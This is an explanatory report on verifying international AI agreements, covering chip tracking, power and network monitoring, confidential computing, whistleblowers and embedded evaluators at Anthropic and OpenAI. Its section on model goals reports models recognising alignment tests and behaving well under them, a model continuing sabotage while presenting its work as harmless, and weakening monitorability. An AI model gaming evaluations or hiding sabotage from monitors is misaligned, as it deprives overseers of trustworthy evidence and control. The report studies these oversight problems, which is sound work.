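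### Nuclear cooperation between the United States and Britain

The United States trusts Britain with nuclear weapons technology. Under a 1958 agreement, the two countries exchange warhead design information, nuclear materials and parts. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States sells Britain the missiles for its nuclear submarines. Those submarines now carry Trident missiles from a pool the two navies share at Kings Bay, Georgia, with warheads that Britain builds itself. These missiles could destroy American cities, but the United States does not demand a treaty limiting how many warheads Britain puts on them.

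Wendt described this calm when he compared British weapons with North Korean ones. It rests on a belief that Britain wants the same outcome as the United States in any nuclear crisis, or at least would never attack the United States. The evidence includes two world wars fought on the same side, decades together in NATO, and daily contact between the people who run the two countries' nuclear programs.

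Even so, their cooperation has not been constant. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. The two governments were discussing closer cooperation in early 1950 when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb as part of the British team, confessed to passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. The United States had judged the British government's goals correctly, but that government had vouched for Fuchs without knowing his. American codebreakers found him by decrypting Soviet messages.

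Shared goals also did not prevent serious quarrels. In 1956 Britain invaded Egypt with France and Israel to regain control of the Suez Canal. The United States forced it to withdraw, partly by refusing to support the pound. Less than two years later the two countries signed the 1958 agreement. By then Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and had something to offer in return, so mutual benefit explains part of the recovery. Britain still depends on the United States for its missiles, which also gives it a strong reason to remain a reliable partner. But neither side appears to have feared a nuclear attack by the other during the Suez quarrel, as one would expect if they trusted each other's basic aims.

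### The Five Eyes and checks between allies

In 1946 Britain and the United States agreed to share nearly everything they learned by intercepting foreign communications. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the following decade, and the group became known as the Five Eyes. The partners share intelligence by default. Their agencies also place staff in one another's offices, so each partner knows the others' people and methods well.

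A partner in an intelligence-sharing alliance cannot easily verify that it receives everything it should, or that the others use its intelligence only in ways it would approve of. But it can stop sharing. The United States cut back its intelligence for New Zealand in the mid-1980s, after New Zealand barred ships that might carry nuclear weapons. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped passing on some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on them were illegal. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false. If the report was right, Britain had stopped trusting the United States on this matter while still trusting it on most others.

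The Five Eyes partners are generally understood not to spy on one another, but the understanding has limits. A 2005 draft directive from the National Security Agency, published by The Guardian in 2013, allowed the agency to target people in partner countries without their governments' knowledge when American interests required it. Other allies have less protection. In 2013 the German government learned that the United States had probably monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Israel ran Jonathan Pollard as a spy inside US naval intelligence until his arrest in 1985.

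Allies also inspect one another openly. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry program checks whether foreign buyers of American weapons, including allies, store and use them as agreed and counts the most sensitive items by serial number. Euratom, the European nuclear agency, has inspected civil nuclear material in its member states, many of them NATO allies, since 1960.

A country that trusts an ally's goals can still use these checks, because a well-meaning government can lose a missile or employ a traitor. Kim Philby, who represented British intelligence in Washington from 1949 to 1951, was a Soviet agent. American officials had him recalled after two of his associates fled to Moscow. An audit of British policy would not have exposed him, because the British government's intentions were what the Americans thought they were.

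### Cheap restraint and costly trust

A kept promise is evidence of shared goals only if breaking it would have been tempting, as with Kydd's costly signals. Much of what the United States gave up in 1991 would not have been tempting to keep. Many of its nuclear artillery shells were in West Germany, where in a war they would have exploded on or near an ally's territory. Once the Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe had broken away, even a hostile United States would have had little use for the shells.

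The Moscow Treaty does not show that arms agreements can work without inspection, for a similar reason. Both countries were already planning to cut their nuclear arsenals. The Biological Weapons Convention was easy for the United States to keep but not for the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons and built them. It may therefore be dangerous for a government to assume that a promise it finds easy to keep is also easy for its rival.

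The alliances are much better evidence that trust in goals can work. A hostile Britain could do enormous damage with what the United States has given it, and the relationship has survived real conflicts of interest. But this trust developed through a world war and decades of close cooperation, and each ally still has practical reasons to stay loyal. Rivals negotiating their first agreement have no such history and can't build one before they sign.

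## Which claims about AI can be checked

Rivals without a long alliance have to check each other's claims, and some claims about AI are much easier to check than others. Inspectors can count chips, and a large training run uses a lot of electricity for weeks, which makes it easier to detect. But an idea for a better training method may exist only in a researcher's notes, and nobody has a reliable way to find out what goals a model has.

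| Claim | Main evidence | How well outsiders could check it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| These chips are in this data center. | Serial numbers, inspections, cameras | Well, if the owner admits inspectors |
| This data center used this much compute. | Power readings, operating records | Roughly |
| No training run exceeded the limit. | Accounts of all chip use, re-run samples | Partly at declared sites, poorly elsewhere |
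| This is the model we have deployed. | Signed records from chips, re-run samples of its answers | Not securely against a determined government |
| We ran this safety test and got this result. | An evaluator in the room, confidential computing | Well with an evaluator present, less securely from a distance |
| Our staff follow this safety procedure. | Interviews, whistleblowers, embedded evaluators | Fairly well, if the procedure affects many people's daily work |
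| We are not researching this method. | Interviews, whistleblowers, records of large experiments | Poorly |
| Our model has the goals we intended. | Its behavior in tests and in use | Very poorly |

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, finds that the European Union, the United States and China already require developers to report on their own systems. It warns that self-reporting does not replace verification by outsiders.

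*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways of verifying such reports into six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement alone. One layer uses security features built into AI chips. Two use devices attached from outside, one with taps on the network between chips and the other with sensors that measure things like power. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

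*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, distinguishes three approaches to verification: oversight, proof and infrastructure. Roughly, an interview counts as oversight, a cryptographic record of a test as proof, and a power sensor in a data center as infrastructure.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centers

A chip registry would work in three steps:

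1. The manufacturer records the serial number and buyer of every AI chip.
2. Each owner reports where it installs its chips, and whenever it moves, sells or destroys any.
3. Inspectors visit data centers, compare the chips there with the registry, and set up cameras to make sure that none leave.

These steps can prove that declared chips are where their owner says they are. They can't show what the chips are computing.

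*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspections could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in. A chip could also prove its location remotely by answering signed messages from servers around the world. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometers from the server. This method would reveal less to foreigners than an inspection, but it requires new chips or an added processor, with better protection for the secret key that a chip uses to sign its replies.

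New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Only ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures nearly all of those chips, and three firms supply the fast memory they need.

Chips that owners have already installed are a bigger problem. According to figures in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a government with an intelligence service could surely find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which roughly limits the size of any hidden cluster.

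Satellites can help find undeclared sites. They reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, because such sites need conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't fully rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government is actively hiding it. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings.

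### Measuring power and network traffic

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that inspectors can roughly estimate a data center's total compute from its electricity use. However, a power meter alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

Sensors on individual chips can give more detail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of a single NVIDIA chip. With this method, inspectors first record the current while the chip does only permitted work, in this case running a model to answer prompts or sitting idle. A program then raises an alarm whenever the current stops resembling that recording, so it needs no examples of forbidden training.

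On the test day, the program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The results are impressive, but they come from one chip and a model that is tiny by current standards. At the same rate, a data center with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them, because a large training run should set off thousands of sensors at once. However, nobody has shown that this works in a real cluster.

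The method also depends on a reference recording that accurately represents permitted work. If the recording is inaccurate, the monitor can miss training with no sign that it is failing. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recording as closely as the monitoring.

Network traffic provides separate evidence of whether chips are training a model or answering questions. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model, whereas a chip that answers questions mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but an outside link only fast enough for text. Inspectors could confirm the limit by examining the equipment, without reading the company's code. The limit would become less useful if developers found efficient ways to train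 a model across many poorly connected groups.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data center as a series of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. Inspectors keep each hash and the time they recorded it. Later they can ask the operator to show that its declared work produces traffic with the same hashes. A match is evidence that the operator did the work it declared, but it does not show whether the agreement allowed that work.

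### Re-running samples of declared work

An operator may say that its chips spent March training a particular model. To check, inspectors can repeat part of the work:

1. During training, the operator regularly saves a copy of the model, along with the code and data it used next.
2. Inspectors choose some of the intervals between saved copies at random.
3. On a computer that both sides trust, they start from the earlier copy and run the declared code on the declared data.
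4. They compare the result with the operator's next saved copy.

If the two copies match, the operator probably did the training it declared. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the parties have to agree in advance on how much difference between the copies to allow.

Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the work. If 5 percent of the intervals are false, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one false interval. If only 1 percent are false, inspectors need a sample of about 300 for the same chance. The same method works for a model in use. Inspectors take a sample of its recorded answers, run the declared model on the same prompts, and check whether the answers match.

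Re-running samples can't reveal work that the operator left out of its declaration, so inspectors also need the power or network records. Re-running also requires a computer that neither side can use to steal the other's models or falsify the results. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" for rival governments, and Baker and colleagues list such computers among the infrastructure still to be built.

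### Confidential computing

A company that lets a rival test its model risks having the model stolen. Confidential computing, a feature of some chips, is meant to prevent this. The company encrypts its model, and the inspectors encrypt their test. Both sides approve in advance the program that will run the test on the model. The chip runs only that program and releases only the agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail", with a digital signature to confirm where the result came from.

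The signature can prove that a particular test ran on a particular model and gave a particular result. If the chips that serve the public also sign their output, outsiders can confirm that the company deployed the model it tested. But no signature can show that the test was good, and an authentic test for biological risks is useless if its questions are the wrong ones.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tried confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand a government determined to break into them. They cite Intel's count of 55 security flaws found in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of the technology. A rival government also has to trust the companies that design and make the chips.

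Inspectors could instead keep the checking equipment separate from the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case that would save snapshots of an AI chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, also favors records that nobody can secretly alter. These records would show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, without exposing the model.

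### Interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors can check some claims about how a company works by interviewing its employees. If a company says that two people must approve every change to its safety controls, inspectors can ask engineers separately to describe the last change. Contradictory answers justify a closer look. To protect trade secrets, the parties can agree in advance on what inspectors may ask about. Baker and colleagues think such methods suit rules that plainly affect most employees' daily work. A procedure that only three executives follow would be much harder to confirm.

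A whistleblower program gives employees a way to contradict their employer. In Baker and colleagues' version, employees can confidentially read some of what the company has told inspectors, and they regularly meet inspectors in person. The program could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. An employee who knew about a second training run would then notice that the declaration omitted it and could report it.

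The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person involved has a 3 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 78 percent with 50 people and 14 percent with five. Developers publicly credited 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, so secrets about earlier frontier models would have been hard to keep. As AI automates more of the research, fewer people will need to know about a violation.

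A lack of whistleblowers is weak evidence of compliance, especially in a country that punishes them severely. The Soviet biological weapons program had an enormous staff, yet it ran for well over a decade before Pasechnik exposed it. National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission, but they may be unable to share their evidence.

### A cap on training compute, from declaration to finding

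Suppose the United States and China agree that no training run may use more than 10^25 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed bans that start at between 10^24 and 10^27. A data center covered by the agreement has 10,000 chips, and each performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. If a chip-day is one chip working for one day, a training run at that rate would reach the cap after about 289,000 chip-days.

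Inspectors could check the data center by following the four goals that Baker and colleagues set for verification, which are steps 2 to 5 here:

1. Declaration. Every 90 days the operator accounts for all 900,000 chip-days. This time it declares 250,000 for one training run, 580,000 for answering users and 70,000 for idle time and repairs.
2. Accuracy. Inspectors re-run random samples to confirm that the training and the answers were as declared.
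3. Compliance. Inspectors calculate the size of the run. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training data. The declared model has 240 billion parameters and trained on 6 trillion fragments, which makes about 8.6 × 10^24 operations. The run kept to the cap.
4. Undeclared work at the site. Inspectors compare the power and network records with the declared total.
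5. Undeclared sites. Inspectors compare the chip registry with factory records, study satellite images, and follow up any reports from whistleblowers or intelligence agencies.
6. Finding. Inspectors report whether the evidence is consistent with the declaration, and describe anything they can't explain.

Measurement errors matter most when a run is close to the cap. If power sensors can measure the site's total work to within 5 percent, the possible error is 45,000 chip-days, far too little to conceal a second run as large as the cap. But the declared run was only 39,000 chip-days short of the cap, so the power readings alone can't prove that it stayed below. Negotiators could solve this by requiring declared runs to stay at least 20 percent below the cap, which would leave a gap of at least 58,000 chip-days.

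Undeclared sites are a more serious problem. The table shows how long an undeclared site would take to reach different caps if its chips were as fast as the declared site's and worked together equally well.

| Chips at the hidden site | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

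A site barely large enough for satellites to detect could exceed the example's cap in a month, so checks every 90 days would probably come too late. A cap of 10^27 would give inspectors much more time but also permit training runs a hundred times larger. The negotiators might therefore have to choose between a cap low enough to prevent the danger they fear and one high enough to verify.

Baker and colleagues treat verification as only about as strong as its weakest part, because a government that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would detect 95 percent of violations at declared sites but 30 percent at hidden ones, the overall chance of detection is only about 30 percent, and better sensors at the declared sites would not raise it.

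Even if all the evidence agrees, inspectors can report only that they found no sign of a violation, as the IAEA does. If the evidence is inconsistent, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation. They could then investigate further, demand more intrusive checks, or ask the operator to pause the cluster.

### When the mechanisms could be ready

The main studies agree that inspections and interviews could begin soon but most technical methods could not. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that the vast majority of the mechanisms they examined needed years of research. The most promising exception was one version of the secure processor that monitors an AI chip. They estimated that engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

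Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think whistleblower programs and interviews need relatively little preparation. But until researchers make substantial progress, they expect that a determined government could get around both the security features in chips and the devices attached from outside. They don't give dates for any of these methods.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate what outsiders could verify now and after five years of serious effort. Outsiders could already verify that countries were pooling resources for a shared project. They could not yet verify compliance with rules about the computations inside data centers, but probably could after the five years. This would require special-purpose equipment in the data centers and a separate data center that both sides had verified.

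This estimate is fairly robust, because Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions. For example, they assumed that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. But the five years begin when governments make a serious effort, and studies like Kimpson's are still at the scale of a single chip. Shih and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing, and did not predict when any would be ready.

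Rules for AI in weapons are harder to verify. Harack and colleagues rate the possibility of verifying them as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years, partly because armies are unlikely to let foreigners examine their weapons' software. In the near term, verification is therefore unlikely to add much to what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen about human involvement in military decisions.

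### Algorithmic research

A cap on compute becomes weaker as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a run of 1.25 × 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that used to require 10^25. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could train it in less than four days. The parties would have to either keep lowering the cap, which would make it harder to verify, or restrict research on training methods.

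Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. Inspectors would find the research much harder to check than the scale of training, because a new method may fit on one page and a few people may be able to test it on a small number of chips. The verification methods that Baker and colleagues describe are designed for work that uses thousands of chips for months, so they don't cover small experiments.

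A ban on dangerous research would also be hard to verify because, as with the Biological Weapons Convention, compliance would depend on the purpose of the work. A lab might learn from the same experiment both how to control a model and how to make it more capable.

Outsiders can still gather some evidence. Large experiments show up in a data center's accounts, and former employees know what their colleagues were working on. For automated AI research, IFP recommends disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. It also wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify how each country manages the risks.

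Automation may weaken this evidence by leaving fewer human researchers who could become whistleblowers. But it may also strengthen it, because an AI agent runs on chips, where a company can record every instruction and experiment. With the kind of records Dong proposes, inspectors might learn more about an AI researcher's work than they could about a human's. Power sensors would help little, because an agent designing a new training method produces much the same readings as one answering customers' questions.

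### What goals a model has

Developers usually judge a model's goals by giving it situations in which it could misbehave and watching what it does. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) use this method to test whether models follow their intended goals. They also test whether models can distinguish a test from real use. This matters because a harmful model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will pass just as a safe one does. A rival state can likewise hide its goals by behaving well under inspection.

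The latest models often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that AISI examined considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of its goals. Anthropic had earlier found that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29 percent of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The tests were different, so the two figures don't measure a trend.

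Outsiders learn almost nothing from a test if they suspect that a harmful model would nearly always recognize it and behave well. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has harmful goals. A safe model always passes the test, while a harmful one that doesn't recognize it passes 20 percent of the time. If a harmful model never recognizes the test, a pass reduces the chance that the model is harmful to about 2 percent. If it recognizes the test 96 percent of the time and always passes when it does, a pass reduces the chance only to 9.7 percent.

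This is a worst case. A model can consider whether it is in a test without deciding that it is or changing its behavior. A model with good goals may also notice signs of a test, so the 96 percent figure is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 has bad goals. But because of that figure, good behavior in those tests is only weak evidence that its goals are good.

Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which has revealed problems that they would have missed from its answers alone. In another study, UK AISI gave models a history in which they had already begun to sabotage a task. The institute looked for mismatches between reasoning and actions, where a model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. It found them in 65 percent of the cases in which Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two older Anthropic models.

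Such evidence may become harder to get. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

An agreement could instead include claims about what a model does in use. A company might promise to release each model to a small group first, record what its agents do, and report incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology also favors shifting the emphasis from tests before release to gradual release and continuous monitoring. Inspectors could check whether the company kept these promises. The records would show how the model had behaved in real situations, but not how it would behave in one that had never arisen, such as its first real chance to escape human control.

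## Why the parties would believe the inspectors

Suppose inspectors report that an American data center kept to a cap on training compute. An official in Beijing who reads the report has seen neither the chips nor the power readings. To believe it, she has to trust the inspectors, the companies that made their sensors, and the experts who interpreted the results. Inspection therefore moves much of her trust from the American operator to other people.

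Some of this is trust in claims, because she can look up how the inspectors' earlier reports turned out and have her own engineers test a sensor. But she can't repeat every measurement, so she also has to trust the inspectors' goals and believe that they want to report accurately when nobody is watching. This requires much less trust than relying on a rival would, because the inspectors need to share only one of her goals, an accurate report, and they have no lead in AI to protect. If their careers depend on a reputation for accuracy, self-interest may be enough to keep them honest.

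The American operator also has to trust the inspectors, but its concern is that they might steal its secrets or help someone attack it.

### Shapiro's regress

In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987), the sociologist Susan Shapiro studied what people do when they depend on agents they don't know, such as the managers of their pension funds. People surround these agents with guardians, including auditors, regulators, licensing bodies and insurers. But the guardians are also agents their clients hardly know, with their own opportunities for abuse, so they need guarding too. Shapiro thought it ironic that people often respond to a failure of trust by also trusting somebody else.

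American auditing later followed this pattern. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress responded by creating a board, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, to inspect auditors. Another firm, KPMG, then hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams.

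The regress can still end in practice. Suppose an inspector would conceal a violation one time in ten. If a second inspector is equally unreliable but independent of the first, both will conceal it only one time in 100. Now suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that the same pressure silences them both, perhaps because one company pays them. The violation then stays hidden about 6 percent of the time, and a third inspector under the same pressure lowers this only to about 5 percent. Adding an inspector therefore helps mainly if the new one answers to a different party.

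Rivals can also check the inspectors, since each has a reason to expose any bias toward the other. Some risk of error will always remain, but they can stop adding checks once they could survive it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The White House Accord calls for outside auditors but leaves their terms to the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto over METR's conclusions.

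OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit that investigates models' behavior, and Goodfire analyzes their internal workings. Their terms vary, and most are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

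| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see, on a continuing basis | Its conclusions, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports, with confidential evidence removed if OpenAI asks |
| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward | Its findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
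| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and some internal alignment tests, for six weeks | Findings about released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Some lessons, although its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organizations but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers its terms too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training." OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards for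 such work yet and says it expects to deepen these relationships.

### Who pays and who selects

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first embedded assessment, only free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It can afford this because donors support it. In August, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI either, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

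Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator, but pays it directly. Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it still has a reason to avoid a damning report that could spoil a valuable business relationship, much as Andersen's consulting work gave it a reason to keep Enron happy. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better, but its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists.

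Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission. Each company chose its own evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce employees who come to its offices, whom it can screen for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which makes it harder for OpenAI to influence the assessment in secret.

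A company that can choose its examiners can avoid the ones it fears most, even if every examiner it picks is honest. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to Britain's state testing institute, though the institute did test a later one. A rival might reasonably want a say in who examines Anthropic, but none of these arrangements gives it one.

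### What a rival learns from a redacted report

In its first embedded assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between August and October, its staff interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

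Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by its models, found only five redactions, and thought they reduced the public's understanding of the risk only a little.

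METR negotiated the right to tell readers when redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to Apollo's work at OpenAI. These rights prevent a company from passing off a censored report as a complete one. But a reader who learns that key evidence is missing still has to take the evaluator's word for what that evidence showed.

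METR has given readers some reason to believe it, because it has published conclusions that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version was less definite, and that METR used figures from it to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

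An inspector's honesty isn't enough if the evidence is ambiguous. METR acknowledged that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies make few structured, falsifiable claims about safety and the science of losing control of AI is still young. A rival that trusts an evaluator's honesty can believe its report that a test took place, but a conclusion that a model is safe is an expert opinion, so the rival must also trust the evaluator's competence.

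In November the British House of Commons' business committee asked for the unredacted METR report, and Anthropic refused. In a letter to the committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day to ask for a confidential copy by December 11. Shapiro would have expected a request like this, since the committee wants to check the inspector's work. Letting the committee read the report in confidence would also be sensible, because it answers to voters and has no AI models to sell. OpenAI has accepted a similar arrangement in Transluce's case, although the reader it chose is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's own board.

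### The comparison with bank examiners

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. METR's access is voluntary, so Anthropic can revoke it, and METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

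The objection that METR has less power than bank examiners is correct. American law gives bank examiners access to a bank's records, and the bank can't choose or dismiss them. If they find a problem, their agency can order the bank to fix it. METR can only publish what it finds and rely on others to act.

Bank examiners generally keep their findings confidential, so those findings would be of little use to a rival bank deciding whether to keep its side of an agreement. For agreements between companies, METR's right to publish is therefore more useful than an examiner's power to give orders. Anthropic could end METR's access, but rivals would notice, as the United States did when Russia refused inspections.

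Legal authority also doesn't guarantee that supervision works. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, who had identified many of its weaknesses but hadn't gotten the bank to fix them in time. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, who said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank. The New York Fed denied that this was why it dismissed her, and a judge threw out her lawsuit.

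Evaluators would have the main strengths of both systems if the legislation Amodei proposes guaranteed their access, preserved their right to publish, and let someone other than the company choose and pay them.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

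The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. He had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

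Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the evidence. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees now know that people who worked on safety lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information. Some will probably say less to evaluators, especially if they aren't sure what the policies allow.

This matters because records don't show everything. METR relied partly on interviews with key employees when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025. Fear also deters whistleblowers. In the earlier example with 50 potential whistleblowers, if fear cut each person's chance of reporting a violation from 3 percent to 1 percent, the chance of at least one report would fall from 78 percent to about 40 percent.

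OpenAI's rules for Apollo restrict these conversations further. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who wanted to reveal a violation to Apollo would have to reveal it to OpenAI as well. Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, also bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This second rule protects OpenAI against rumors, but the first is harder to justify. A rival should give little weight to a report that employees raised no concerns under that rule.

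### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

States also have to worry that inspectors may be working for someone else. After the Gulf War, a UN commission, UNSCOM, searched Iraq for banned weapons, mostly with experts on loan from governments. Iraq often accused them of spying, and in early 1999 the Washington Post and other newspapers reported that the accusation was partly true.

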